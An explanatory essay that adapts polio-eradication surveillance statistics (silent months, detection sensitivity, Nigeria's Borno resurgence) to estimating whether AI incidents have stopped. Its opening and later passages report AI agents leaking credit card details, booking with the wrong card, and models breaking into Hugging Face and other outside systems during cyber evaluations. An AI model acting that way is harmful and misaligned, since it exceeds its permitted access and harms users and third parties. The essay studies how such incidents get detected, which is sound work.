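Automatic scoring can miss harm even when it examines every run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues observed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. When they used a language model to search the logs of several tests, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

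Other harms are serious only in total. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. In one, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. A reviewer who judged each image separately might rate none of them as severe.

The last step can fail even when the harm is obvious. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Willison recounts that the company did not yet know which model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Gomez and colleagues describe a harder case, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody confirmed whether AI had played a part. They discarded the case because their first criterion is whether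 AI was a cause.

The Hugging Face incident also had two detection streams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that the security teams of both companies detected the activity. Either the developer or the victim can therefore detect a break-in, and the formula for two polio streams applies if the two streams are independent. They were not fully independent here, since identifying the model required information from OpenAI.

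### From the steps to a monthly sensitivity

Suppose a company tests its models' hacking skills and wants to know whether any of them has broken into an outside system. Suppose also that a break-in has an 80% chance of leaving a usable record, that reviewers examine 20% of such records, and that they recognise half of the break-ins in the records they examine. The fourth step has a probability of 1, because the company knows that its own model was running. The chance of recognising a break-in is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8%. If the company reports every break-in it recognises, p is also 8%.

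Suppose that the harm class, if present, produces two break-ins a month on average. The expected number of reports is 2 × 0.08, or 0.16 a month. If break-ins follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one report is:

s = 1 − e^(−0.16) = 14.8%

This is slightly lower than the 15.4% that would result from exactly two break-ins every month, because some months have none. If the harm is present, the chance of 24 months without a report is 2.1%. If the prior q is 50%, those 24 months without a report raise the probability of freedom from the harm to 97.9%.

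Changing one step while keeping the others the same can alter this result considerably.

| Illustrative case | p | Monthly sensitivity | Probability of freedom after 24 silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8% | 14.8% | 97.9% |
| A usable record always exists | 10% | 18.1% | 99.2% |
| Reviewers recognise 1 break-in in 10 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 68.3% |
| Reviewers examine 2% of records | 0.8% | 1.6% | 59.5% |

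The table also suggests that extra effort would help more in examining records than in keeping them. Examining every record could raise p fivefold, whereas perfect record-keeping could raise it by only a quarter.

All these inputs are guesses, and multiplying them turns moderate uncertainty about each into large uncertainty about p. If the chance of a usable record is between 50% and 95%, the share examined between 5% and 40%, and the chance of recognition between 20% and 80%, then p could be anywhere from 0.5% to 30%. The probability of freedom could then be anywhere from 56% to more than 99.9%.

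Using the average value of p does not solve this. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, its average is still 8%, but the probability of freedom after 24 months without a report is only 76%. Nearly all of the doubt comes from the low value, because a register would often stay empty if p were 1% but almost never if p were 15%. The analyst has to calculate the chance of no reports for each value of p and then average those chances.

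The absence of reports does little to help choose the model's inputs. Meletis and colleagues make the same point about livestock, noting that where a disease is absent, surveillance produces no true positives that could show how well it detects the disease. Polio programmes can estimate how often the notification and sampling steps succeed from data on children paralysed by other conditions, who go through the same clinics. A company would need comparable events with known causes in its logs to measure how often its reviewers notice them.

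### Where the multiplication fails

Step values taken from ordinary runs may be wrong for harmful ones. A company might keep usable records of 80% of all runs but a smaller share of break-ins, because a break-in is more likely to involve processes that the trajectory leaves out. The values can also be too low. If reviewers concentrate on hacking tests, they may examine 20% of all runs but nearly all of those in which a break-in could occur.

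Incidents can also come in groups. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents affected the same organisation, and a reviewer who recognised one of the four would probably have recognised the rest. If break-ins in the illustrative case still averaged two a month but always came in groups of four, which reviewers recognised or missed together, there would be only one chance of detection every two months on average. The probability of freedom after 24 silent months would fall from 97.9% to 72%. Ignoring the grouping would therefore overstate that probability, and Nightingale and colleagues warn of a similar error if polio infections cluster within schools.

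The most damaging failure is a single fault that hides every incident. Anthropic told Claude that its test environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. This mistake let the models reach real systems and gave the company little reason to search the transcripts for break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. Until someone questioned whether the environment was offline, another month without a report added almost no evidence that there had been no incidents.

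A shared fault of this kind limits how high the probability of freedom can be. Let f be the chance that such a fault exists and lasts for the whole period without reports. If the harm is present, the chance of no reports is f + (1 − f)(1 − s)ᵀ, which is at least f. So with a prior of 50%, the probability of freedom cannot exceed 1/(1 + f). The table applies this to the illustrative case.

| Chance of a fault that hides everything (f) | After 24 silent months | After ten silent years |
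|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

With a 10% chance of such a fault, the correct figure after 24 months is 89.3%. Lowering p from 8% to 7.2% to allow for the fault would give 96.9%, which is too high because this method treats the fault as if it affected each incident separately.

The fault should instead go at the start of the tree, as a category node with one branch where the fault exists and one where it does not. Martin, Cameron and Greiner included ways to handle dependence between animals and between streams. For more complicated systems, Meletis and colleagues describe Bayesian belief networks, which represent each variable and the others it depends on. Neither method gives a value for f, and an analyst can include only faults that somebody has thought of.

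A second stream of reports that does not share the fault can raise the maximum probability of freedom. Suppose f is 10% and victims recognise and report 3% of break-ins, whether or not the developer's monitoring works. Adding this stream raises the probability of freedom after 24 months without a report from 89.3% to 97.2%. If the developer instead improved its monitoring to catch every break-in except when the fault was present, the probability would reach only 90.9%.

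Having many sources does not guarantee this benefit, because several may depend on the same disclosure. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source and collected 602 candidate records, 115 of them duplicates. They caution that the sources overlap and were not a random sample, so the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody found. If a news article, a database entry and a security advisory all depend on the developer's announcement, they count as one stream, and all three will miss an incident that a fault hides from the developer.

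## How long a silence must last

The monthly sensitivities calculated so far assume that a harm, if present, stays at the same level from month to month. Poliovirus infections instead rise and fall with the number of people who can still catch the virus, and a chain of infections can end by chance. Epidemiologists therefore simulate these chains to estimate how long a case-free period must last before the virus is probably gone.

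### Simulating the last infections

*Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (Eichner and Dietz, 1996) introduced the simulation that most later work follows. The simulation represents a fairly poor country of 200,000 people who are all equally likely to meet one another.

The simplest models of this kind sort people into susceptible, infected and immune groups. People are born susceptible, may become infected, and become immune when they recover. Vaccination moves people straight from the susceptible group to the immune group. Without it, nearly all of the 4,000 or so children born each year in such a population would eventually catch the virus. With type 1, that would mean about 20 paralytic cases a year, so long silences become likely only once vaccination has made infections rare.

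The computer draws each birth, infection, recovery and death at random, with probabilities that depend on how many people are in each group. Chance differences nearly cancel out when thousands of people are infected, but if only five are infected, all five may recover before they infect anyone else. Epidemiologists call this local extinction of the virus *fade-out*. Each infection also has a small chance of causing paralysis, and the model assumes that surveillance finds every paralytic case.

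Vallejo, Pearson and colleagues (2019) describe the rest of the procedure in *Evaluating the probability of silent circulation of polio in small populations*. Each run starts at the level of infection that a population reaches after a long history of polio. It assumes that a paralytic case has just occurred, and it stops after ten years. The computer then divides the run into intervals that each begin with a case. Some intervals end with another case, and others end when the virus dies out. The chance that the virus is still circulating after t years without a case is:

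intervals with at least t years of circulation and no case / (all intervals ending in fade-out + intervals of at least t years ending in a case)

When calculating the chance that the virus is still circulating after a long silence, the denominator must include every interval that ends in fade-out, because the silence lasts forever once the virus has gone. Suppose 100 runs all end in fade-out and contain another 400 intervals between successive cases. The virus took more than three years to die out in 4 of the 100 final intervals, and 2 of the 400 gaps between cases lasted more than three years. There are therefore 102 intervals with no case for three years, and the virus is still circulating at that point in 6 of them, so the chance of continued circulation is 5.9%. Only 0.5% of the gaps between cases were that long, but that figure leaves out the final intervals and so doesn't measure the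 chance of continued circulation.

Eichner and Dietz found that after two years without a case, the chance of silent infections could still be as high as 38%. The case-free period had to exceed three years to give 95% confidence that the virus was gone. After five years, the chance of continued circulation was between 0.1% and 1%.

As the silence lengthens, we can be more confident that the virus has died out, both because it has had more time to do so and because, if it had survived, it would probably have paralysed someone. A simpler calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 people are infected at the time of the last reported case. Each infects one other person on average and stays infectious for an average of 28 days, and 1 in 200 new infections causes paralysis. The table gives the chance that the virus has died out.

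| Years since the last reported case | Nobody looks for cases | Surveillance finds half, and reports none | Surveillance finds every case, and reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 52% |
| 2 | 57% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 68% | 94% | 98% |

Much of the confidence after three years therefore comes from the virus's tendency to die out, and would exist even without surveillance.

Two choices in the original procedure affect its results. Vallejo and colleagues found that assuming a case at the start usually makes continued circulation look more likely than it is. Real cases tend to occur during surges in infection, which use up susceptible people, and the virus is most likely to die out in the lull that follows. Stopping each run after ten years has the opposite effect, because it cuts short the longest silences. In their model, which has no vaccination, this cutoff hardly matters for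 a population of 10,000 but matters a good deal for one of 20,000 or more.

### The rule came before the model

The polio certifiers had already chosen three years when this simulation appeared. WHO's *Report of the 1st Meeting of the Global Commission* (1995) took the period from the Americas, where certifiers had required three years without a confirmed case under adequate surveillance, and gives no calculation for it. Smallpox certifiers had required at least two years, but their task was easier because smallpox had no silent carriers, so the virus was gone once people stopped getting sick.

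The last case of paralysis caused by indigenous wild poliovirus in the Americas occurred in Peru in 1991, and the region was certified free of it in September 1994. In between, health workers investigated 6,000 cases of acute flaccid paralysis, and laboratories tested 25,000 stool samples without finding wild poliovirus.

In an analysis published in 1998, Debanne and Rowland used the region's surveillance data to estimate the chance that the virus was still circulating undetected. According to Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, the estimate was below 5% after four years without a confirmed case, a year longer than the region had waited.

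According to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, certifiers in the Americas relied on a retrospective statistical analysis of surveillance data, and the simulation, done to inform their deliberations, gave additional support for a three-year minimum. The global eradication programme then kept that minimum in its plan for 2004 to 2008. The models thus supported an existing rule, but only narrowly, since one required more than three years and the other four.

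The certifiers also set conditions on which years could count. WHO's *Report of the second meeting of the Global Commission* (1998) bases certification on the principle that the risk of unrecognised circulation falls towards zero if excellent surveillance keeps finding nothing. At least 80% of the expected surveillance reports had to arrive on time, including those from places with no cases, so a clinic that sent no report was not counted as having no cases. Under the 1995 report, the final global certification also could not leave any "blind" spots, such as countries at war.

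### Why three years became a range

In *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (2015), Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modeled real places instead of the hypothetical country. They ran each model 1,000 times, first with perfect detection of paralytic cases and then with their best estimate of actual surveillance. The table shows how long each place had to go without a detection for 95% confidence that wild virus was gone.

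| Place and virus type | If surveillance finds every case | With estimated actual surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, type 1 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Northern India, type 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Northwest Nigeria, type 1 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Israel, type 1 | 15 months | 11 months, with sewage testing |
| Northwest Nigeria, type 3 | 34 months | 45 months |

Across all the settings and virus types, the required period ranged from about half a year to three years with perfect detection.

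The differences arise mainly from how many people each infected person goes on to infect. If this number is well below one, the virus soon dies out, as in northern India, where vaccination had raised immunity quickly. If it is well above one, infections multiply and someone is soon paralysed. Tajikistan had a large outbreak in 2010 followed by an intensive vaccination response, so cases came close together and then stopped. In the model, Tajikistan's surveillance had only a 20% chance of detecting the first case, but this barely affected the necessary wait after the last case.

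The longest silences occur when each infected person infects about one other. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* therefore uses that rate as its worst case. Partial vaccination can cause this by slowing the virus without stopping it. In northwest Nigeria, gaps in vaccination between 2010 and 2013 allowed type 3 infections to continue for a long time without cases. Type 3 infections are only a fifth as likely as type 1 infections to cause paralysis.

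Poliovirus is more likely to persist in a larger community, but it also causes more paralytic cases there, so a long silence while it circulates is less likely. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues simulated isolated communities without vaccination and found that type 1 poliovirus circulated for at least ten years in 3% of runs with 10,000 people, 34% with 20,000 and 88% with 50,000. Communities of about 20,000 needed the longest silence. At that size, reaching 95% confidence that the virus was gone took about two and a half years if surveillance found every case, but up to nine years if it found only one in ten.

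A community that mixes with its neighbours is less of a problem than an isolated one, because its infections spread to places with better surveillance, where someone detects the resulting cases. A national reporting rate can therefore look good while one isolated community of 20,000 goes unwatched, and that community determines how long certifiers must wait.

### The dispute over long silences

When polio resurfaced in Nigeria in 2016, researchers asked whether the virus could circulate undetected for more than three years in small populations that vaccinators could not reach. Vallejo and colleagues reported in 2017 that a population of 10,000 had a 22% chance of a gap of at least three years between successive cases, even if surveillance detected every case. If 22% were the risk of wrongly declaring a region free of polio, the three-year rule would be unsafe.

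Kalkowska and colleagues rebuilt that model in 2018 and could not reproduce the result. Their highest figure was 12%, and they never found the reason for the difference. The percentage included only runs with at least two detected cases; as a share of all runs, it was 9%. The high figures depended on assuming that each infected person would infect 20 others in a fully susceptible population, which the original team had acknowledged was unrealistic.

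None of these figures is the chance that the virus remains after a long silence. Kalkowska and colleagues calculated that chance with each infected person infecting 10 others instead of 20. In a population of 10,000, it took 3.3 to 3.4 years of silence to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone, slightly longer than the rule allows. But the model assumed that infected people recover at a constant rate, which leaves 4% of them still infectious after three months. With a more realistic spread of recovery times, the wait fell to between 2.4 and 2.6 years.

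In 2019 Vallejo and colleagues used the same measure as Eichner and Dietz and still found silent circulation lasting more than three years in small, unvaccinated populations. They argued that certifiers should reconsider the three-year threshold for such places. Their model also included fading immunity to infection, but how fast it faded made little difference.

Others doubt that such populations exist. In the 2018 reanalysis, the virus died out within 15 years in more than 99.7% of runs, so a small, fully isolated community would probably have lost it long ago. Communities in contact with one another could keep reinfecting each other and prolong the silence, but they would also be more likely to infect people elsewhere whose cases would be detected. Kalkowska and colleagues left open which effect would be larger.

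*Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio* reached a more pessimistic conclusion from historical data. It fitted a separate model to each American state's monthly case reports from the 1930s to the 1950s, before the vaccine. In simulations from these models, the virus could circulate for more than 30 months without a reported case if there were fewer than 100 infections a month. Thousands of infections could occur before anyone reported one. The researchers argued that such undetected spread is even more likely today, because vaccination keeps infections at a low level without always stopping them.

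This result shows that long silences can happen, but not how likely the virus is to be present after one. It also depends on an unusual model of reporting. The earlier figure of 600 infections for a 95% chance of a case is based on every infection having the same independent chance of causing paralysis. The state models instead draw each month's total of reported cases from a distribution with its own spread, so a month with many infections is more likely to have no reports. If reporting is that erratic, the simpler models overstate how strongly a silence indicates that the virus is gone.

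In 2013, sewage tests in Israel found type 1 poliovirus circulating in a partly immune population, although nobody was paralysed. Most people had received the inactivated vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does not reliably stop people from catching the virus and passing it on. In about a quarter of the 2015 simulations of this episode, the virus circulated for roughly a year without causing a single case of paralysis. Waiting longer for cases is therefore a poor way to check for silent spread in such a population, and sewage testing is a better one.

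With perfect detection, the two competing models for small populations differ by about a year in how long a silence must last. Reducing detection to one case in ten adds more than six years in a community of the worst size. The quality of surveillance in the least accessible places therefore matters more to certifiers than which model is right.

### Counting from the last sighting

Conservation biologists face a similar problem when nobody has seen a species for years. They usually know far less about how the species reproduces and dies than epidemiologists know about polio, so they need a method that uses only the dates of past sightings. The statistician Andrew Solow proposed one in 1993.

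A record covers T months and contains n sightings, the last of them in month t. If the species survived throughout and people kept seeing it at the same average rate, each sighting was equally likely to fall anywhere in the record. The chance that any one of them fell in the first t months is t/T, so the chance that all of them did is:

(t/T)ⁿ

An AI harm class might have five reports in three years, the last in month 24 of 36. If incidents had continued at the same rate, the chance of a silence of at least a year at the end of the record would be (24/36)⁵, or 13%. The silence would have to last about 20 months for that chance to fall to 5%.

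This 13% is the chance of the silence if the harm continues, not the probability that it continues. That also depends on the prior and on how well the alternative explains the same dates. Suppose that the harm, if it stopped, was equally likely to have stopped at any time during the record, and that the reporting rate is unknown, with a standard noninformative prior. The record then multiplies the odds that the harm is still occurring by:

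(n − 1) / ((T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

In the example this is 4/4.06, or 0.98. Someone who began by giving a 50% probability that the harm was continuing should still give it almost exactly 50%. A final year without reports is somewhat surprising if the harm continued, but five reports spread over two years would also be surprising if it had stopped early in the record, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The method also requires people to search equally hard throughout the silence. For example, the dates Anthropic's four break-ins became known depended on when the company searched its transcripts. A year without further discoveries would mean little if nobody had searched again.

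### A clock for AI incidents

For a harm that continues at a steady rate, the required silence depends on m, the number of reports that surveillance would be expected to produce in that time if the harm were present. If reports arrive independently, a silence multiplies the odds of absence by eᵐ. Raising the probability of absence from 50% to 95% requires an m of about 2.9, and raising it from 10% to 95% requires about 5.1. This calculation ignores the possibility that the harm dies out by itself, as polio tends to do, which is a cautious choice for AI.

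Solow's formula needs the time of the last sighting, and the polio simulation begins with a case, so neither gives a starting point for a harm class that nobody has ever reported. The count of silence can start only when systems capable of the harm are in use and somebody is examining their records. The required silence also depends on the design prevalence. Suppose this is one break-in per million agent runs, and the detection probability is the earlier illustrative 8%. Moving from a 50% prior to 95% confidence that break-ins are rarer than this would take about 37 million runs without a report. Ruling out one per 10 million with the same confidence would take 370 million.

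These figures are in runs because the number of runs in a month changes with use. At a steady million runs a month, a company takes just over three years to reach 37 million. If it starts at that rate and use doubles every six months, it takes about 14 months. If use halves every six months, the total never reaches 9 million, so no period of silence is long enough.

The same correction can greatly change the result of the sighting calculation. With use doubling every six months, only 24% of the runs in the 36-month record came before the last of the five reports. Replacing t/T with this share reduces the result from 13% to less than 0.1%. If use had been halving instead, 95% of the runs would have come before the last report, and the result would be 78%. The same length of silence can therefore be strong evidence that something has changed, or almost none, depending on the trend in use.

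Measuring a silence in runs works only if detection keeps up with them. If a company's reviewers can examine only 20,000 transcripts a month, doubling the number of runs halves the share they examine. The expected number of reports stays the same, so the extra runs add no evidence. In that case, the best measure is the number of runs that somebody has examined. For harms without an agreed unit of exposure, such as deepfakes, analysts would have to use months instead and state what they assume about growth.

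Because a new model may introduce the harm, analysts can apply the reintroduction probability r at each release instead of each month. If a harm class has a 95% probability of being absent and a new model has a 20% chance of introducing it, the probability of absence falls to 76% on the day of release. In the illustrative case, returning to 95% would take about 22 million more runs without a report, compared with 37 million when starting from a prior of 50%.

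Frequent releases can prevent a silence from ever being long enough. If a new model is released every 10 million runs, each release has the same 20% chance of introducing the harm, and none removes it, the probability of freedom from the harm just before each release would settle at about 80%. It would stay there however many years passed without a report. A developer could raise that probability by examining more runs between releases, or by showing that a particular update is unlikely to introduce the harm. A small change to the user interface, for instance, would hardly justify assuming a 20% chance.

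Changes outside the model can matter just as much. Anthropic's break-ins depended on a misunderstanding with a testing partner about internet access, so for that harm class, a new partner or network configuration would be as good a reason as a new model to discount the earlier period without reports.

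## Combining the evidence, and a test in Nigeria

The quality of surveillance usually changes during a period with no reported cases, as clinics close and new sewage sampling sites open. Infected travellers can also bring the virus back. Epidemiologists allow for both by updating, each month, the probability that the area is free of the virus.

### The monthly update

If x is the odds that infection is present at the design prevalence, each month without reports multiplies x by 1 − s, the chance of no reports that month if infection is present.

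Reintroduction pushes the odds back up. If infection has a chance r of arriving during the month, the probability of freedom shrinks by a factor of 1 − r, and the probability of presence grows by the same amount. This changes the odds from x to (x + r)/(1 − r). Applying the arrival first and then the silence gives:

new odds of presence = (1 − s) × (x + r) / (1 − r)

The probability of freedom is 1/(1 + these odds). The new odds become the starting point for the next month, which can have its own values of s and r.

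Suppose q is 0.5, s is 7% every month, and there is no reintroduction. The odds of presence start at 1. After one silent month they are 0.93, and the probability of freedom is 51.8%. After 23 silent months the odds are 0.93²³, or 0.188, and the probability of freedom is 84%. Adding a reintroduction chance of 1 in 1,000 a month lowers this only to 83%.

### Twenty-three silent months in Nigeria

Nightingale and colleagues tested the method on Nigeria, where they already knew the outcome. After a case of wild type 1 poliovirus in Kano state on 24 July 2014, neither paralysis surveillance nor sewage testing found the virus anywhere in the country from August 2014 to June 2016.

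Each month, the model updates the chance of detection in each of the 774 districts and combines these chances into a national sensitivity. This is the chance of a detection if infection is present at 1 in 100,000 in at least one district. Districts with low immunity, recent detections or infected neighbours get more weight, so good surveillance there raises the national figure more than it would elsewhere.

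The researchers set the prior at around 50% and the reintroduction chance at about 1 in 1,000 a month. The reintroduction chance is low because, outside Nigeria, type 1 virus was still endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the uncertainty in each step affected the result.

Estimated national sensitivity was only 5% to 9% a month. By July 2016, the probability of freedom had reached 85.2%, with a 95% uncertainty range of 77.1% to 90.0%. The hand calculation, which uses the middle of the sensitivity range, gives a similar result.

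Paralysis surveillance alone would have given a 75% probability of freedom, and sewage testing alone 65%. With a prior of 50%, those are odds of 3 to 1 and about 1.9 to 1. If the two streams are independent, their odds multiply to about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%.

In July 2016, the virus paralysed two children in the north-eastern state of Borno. It had been circulating all along.

The same model gave a higher probability of freedom from wild polio for the next period without cases. Nigeria's last case occurred in August 2016, and by August 2020, when certifiers declared the African region free of wild polio, the probability was 98.2% (97.5% to 98.5%). Monthly sensitivity had risen to between 6% and 12%, mainly because the country had opened many more sewage sampling sites. From mid-2018, sewage testing was the more sensitive of the two surveillance streams. The probability passed 95%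 about two months sooner than the 2.9 years in Eichner and Dietz's simulation. Treating sensitivity as constant would have added five months to the time Nightingale and colleagues' model took to reach 95%.

### What happened in Borno

Armed insurgents held large parts of Borno. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017) report in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* that no vaccination or surveillance took place in those areas. For two years, polio workers could not properly reach about half of the state's settlements. Four children in three districts developed paralysis between 4 July and 21 August 2016. Two had never received polio vaccine, and the other two had not completed the course.

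*Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023) used satellite images of settlements to estimate that about 468,800 children under five were trapped in inaccessible parts of Borno in December 2016. Before the discovery, many people in the polio programme had believed these populations were too small and scattered to sustain the virus. All four children had come out of the inaccessible areas, and surveillance detected the virus because people had escaped to places where health workers could examine them.

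The virus had been spreading undetected for much longer than 23 months. Nnadi and colleagues identified its closest known relative as a virus found in Borno in 2013. Forbi and colleagues give the year as 2011, as does *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict*. The earlier date would mean five years of undetected spread. The national count of months without a reported case had restarted whenever a case appeared elsewhere in Nigeria, so it hid a longer gap in one part of the country.

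The standard check on surveillance, the rate of paralysis from other causes, also failed to reveal the problem. Nightingale and colleagues found that nearly all districts met the target, and many had rates at least ten times higher than it required. But a district can have a high rate because health workers find many cases in the towns they can visit, even if nobody visits the villages outside them. Nnadi and colleagues also describe inconsistent reporting in some fully accessible areas.

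### Forecasts made during the silence

Two earlier models had reached similar or higher figures after a much shorter period without cases. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* used data up to 31 March 2015, eight months after the last case, and estimated an 84% probability that type 1 virus was gone from the country. Even on its most pessimistic assumptions, which included surveillance that missed half of all paralytic cases, it forecast a 93% probability by the end of 2015. These high probabilities came partly from the gap between the last two cases, which was 58 days, compared with an average of five or six days since 2012. The longer gap suggested that few infections remained and would soon die out.

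The study also estimated at least a 95% chance that, if the virus had survived, a new case would appear by the end of 2015. The virus had survived, but no case appeared until July 2016. This is a more serious miss than the 84% estimate, because such a long gap without cases was very unlikely under the model if the virus was still present.

The same model made an accurate forecast for a different virus, a type 2 strain in Nigeria that descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccine and had regained the ability to cause paralysis. According to the model, this strain was almost certainly still circulating, and a new case followed on 16 May 2015, very near the middle of the predicted range of dates. The model's weak point was the assumption that the location of infected people does not matter, because surveillance will find cases in proportion to its overall sensitivity. This holds if the health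 system misses cases at random, but in Borno it missed every case in particular places.

In *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib (2016) represented location by dividing Kano into 1,322 population centres with people travelling between them. They fitted the model to past cases and estimated a 91% probability that the virus was gone from the state by October 2015. Another year without cases would have raised this to 99%.

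The forecast for Kano may well have been correct, but extending it to the rest of Africa was a mistake. Kano had reported five of Nigeria's six cases in 2014, including the last one, and every other state had gone longer without reporting a case. The researchers therefore described 91% as an upper bound on the probability that the virus had gone from all of Africa, and Kano as the place where it was most likely to remain. But a longer period without reports is stronger evidence of absence only if surveillance is at least as good. Borno had gone longer than Kano without reporting a case partly because nobody could look for cases in much of the state.

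In a note added in August 2016, McCarthy and colleagues acknowledged that their model depended on continued vaccination and good surveillance, and that the inaccessible areas had neither. Under all the models they knew of, five years of spread without a paralytic case was extremely unlikely, so they concluded that surveillance had probably failed in those areas.

### Whether the reappearance counts against the method

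An 85.2% probability of freedom leaves a 14.8% chance that the virus is still present. If the method is accurate, the virus should reappear after about one in seven such periods without detections, so a single reappearance cannot refute the method. A reappearance would have been much stronger evidence against an estimate of 99%.

Nightingale and colleagues regard the two periods as support for their method, because using the model to decide when to declare the virus gone would have given the right answer both times. In 2016 the probability that the virus was gone was below 95%, a common threshold for making that declaration, and the virus was still there. In 2020 the probability was above 95%, and nobody has found the virus in Nigeria since.

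The record is less impressive as a test of the probabilities themselves. Someone who knew nothing about polio and said 50% both times would have given the two actual outcomes a joint probability of 25%. The model gave them 14.5% (14.8% × 98.2%), and someone who said 93% and then 99% would have given them 6.9% (7% × 99%). With only two outcomes, differences this small could be due to luck, so they don't show which forecaster is best.

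The test was also retrospective. The researchers already knew when the virus had reappeared, and they cite the model's match with events as a sign that their prior and design prevalence were reasonable. That match cannot also be an independent test of those settings. A forecast for Afghanistan and Pakistan, published before anyone knows the outcome, would be a better test.

A bigger concern is that the figure stayed at 85% because surveillance had low sensitivity across the whole country, while the model included little information about the surveillance gap in Borno. If Nigeria had doubled or tripled its efforts everywhere except in the insurgent-held areas, raising the estimated national sensitivity to 20% a month, the model's probability of freedom after 23 months without a detection would have been about 99%. Yet surveillance would have been no more likely to find the virus where it was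 actually circulating.

Kalkowska and colleagues later built a model of Borno and neighbouring Yobe that included this gap. It contains two groups that are cut off from 2013 onwards, with no surveillance inside them. In simulations starting in 2014, the virus persisted at a low level and caused an outbreak in 2016 in 19.5% of runs. On these assumptions, the outbreak in Borno was unlucky but not surprising. However, the researchers knew which communities to isolate and when, which forecasters in 2015 did not.

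The three-year rule prevented a premature certification, since the silence ended after about two years. But the World Health Organization (WHO) had already removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, after 14 months of silence.

### The prior and the threshold

The calculation requires a probability of freedom for the first month, and most studies choose 50%. *Combining information from surveys of several species* used that figure for a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, even though nobody had ever recorded the parasite there. Nightingale and colleagues chose the same figure for Nigeria, although the evidence there was very different, as the virus had paralysed a child just before the period without reported cases began.

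In the earlier example, with s at 7%, the 23 months without a report multiply the odds of freedom by 5.3, whatever the prior.

| Prior probability of freedom | After 23 silent months |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 94% |
| 90% | 98% |

Nightingale and colleagues concede that a 50% prior might be optimistic straight after a detection. They suggest choosing the prior, perhaps with help from an expert panel, according to whether the last case came at the tail of an epidemic or was part of a sporadic chain of infections. The choice matters more here than in the polio simulations because the monthly update has no term for the virus dying out by chance, so the prior has to include the possibility that it died out around the time of the last case. For Nigeria, a prior of 50% or lower matched events better than a higher one. By August 2020 the choice mattered much less,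 as every prior they tried led to a probability of elimination above 95%.

The design prevalence had an even larger effect. With a threshold of 1 infection per 100,000 children, the estimated probability that the virus was gone was still 85% after 23 months. With 1 per 10,000, it passed 95% after about a year, in mid-2015, and with 1 per 1,000 it did so within four months. From a prior of 50%, reaching 95% in 12 months takes a monthly sensitivity of about 22%, and reaching it in four months takes about 52%. The virus was easier to detect at higher thresholds only because they implied more infections to find, not because surveillance had improved.

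A high probability of freedom at 1 per 10,000 could therefore have been correct while the virus persisted at a lower level. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* estimated that, after five years without a detection in Australia, the probability of freedom was 96.9% at a threshold of 1 per 100,000 but only 56.5% at 1 per million. The lower threshold corresponds to about 20 infections in the whole country, and monthly sensitivity at that level was 0.9%.

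An AI company faces the same choice when it decides what rate of break-ins to rule out. If it sets a high threshold, a short period without reports will produce a reassuring probability. Publishing the result for several thresholds would show readers how much the probability depends on the threshold.

### A ceiling set by places where nobody looks

Borno shows why more months of silence cannot always bring the probability of freedom close to 100%. Let h be the chance that the infection, if present, exists only where nobody looks. Silence gradually rules out the other possibilities but has no effect on this one. With no reintroduction, the probability of freedom after T silent months is:

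q / (q + (1 − q) × (h + (1 − h)(1 − s)ᵀ))

As T grows, the last term disappears and the probability approaches q/(q + (1 − q)h). If q is 0.5 and h is 0.1, this is 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

The table uses a prior of 50% and a monthly sensitivity of 7% wherever there is surveillance.

| Chance that the infection is only where nobody looks (h) | After 23 silent months | After five silent years | After endless silence |
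|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 79% | 90% | 91% |
| 30% | 70% | 76% | 77% |

Continued lack of reports also changes where the infection is likely to be. With h at 10%, the unwatched places start with 10% of the probability of presence. Their share rises to 37% after 23 months without reports and to 90% after five years. By then, another year of routine surveillance would add almost no information, while a single visit to the unwatched places could add a lot.

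h can be far larger than the unwatched share of the population. Conflict in Borno kept out vaccinators as well as surveillance teams, so the virus was most likely to survive where nobody could find it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a country's children live in inaccessible areas and that each is ten times as likely as other children to belong to the last infected community. h is then 17%, and with a prior of 50% the ceiling is 86%. An analyst who used the population share of 2% would have put it at 98%.

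Contact with the outside world can raise the ceiling, because infections then spread to places with better surveillance. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a poorly vaccinated group inside a larger, well-monitored population. When a small group had little outside contact and no surveillance, reaching 95% confidence took about five years. The researchers left the case of a completely isolated group with no surveillance out of their graphs, because nobody could have detected the virus there.

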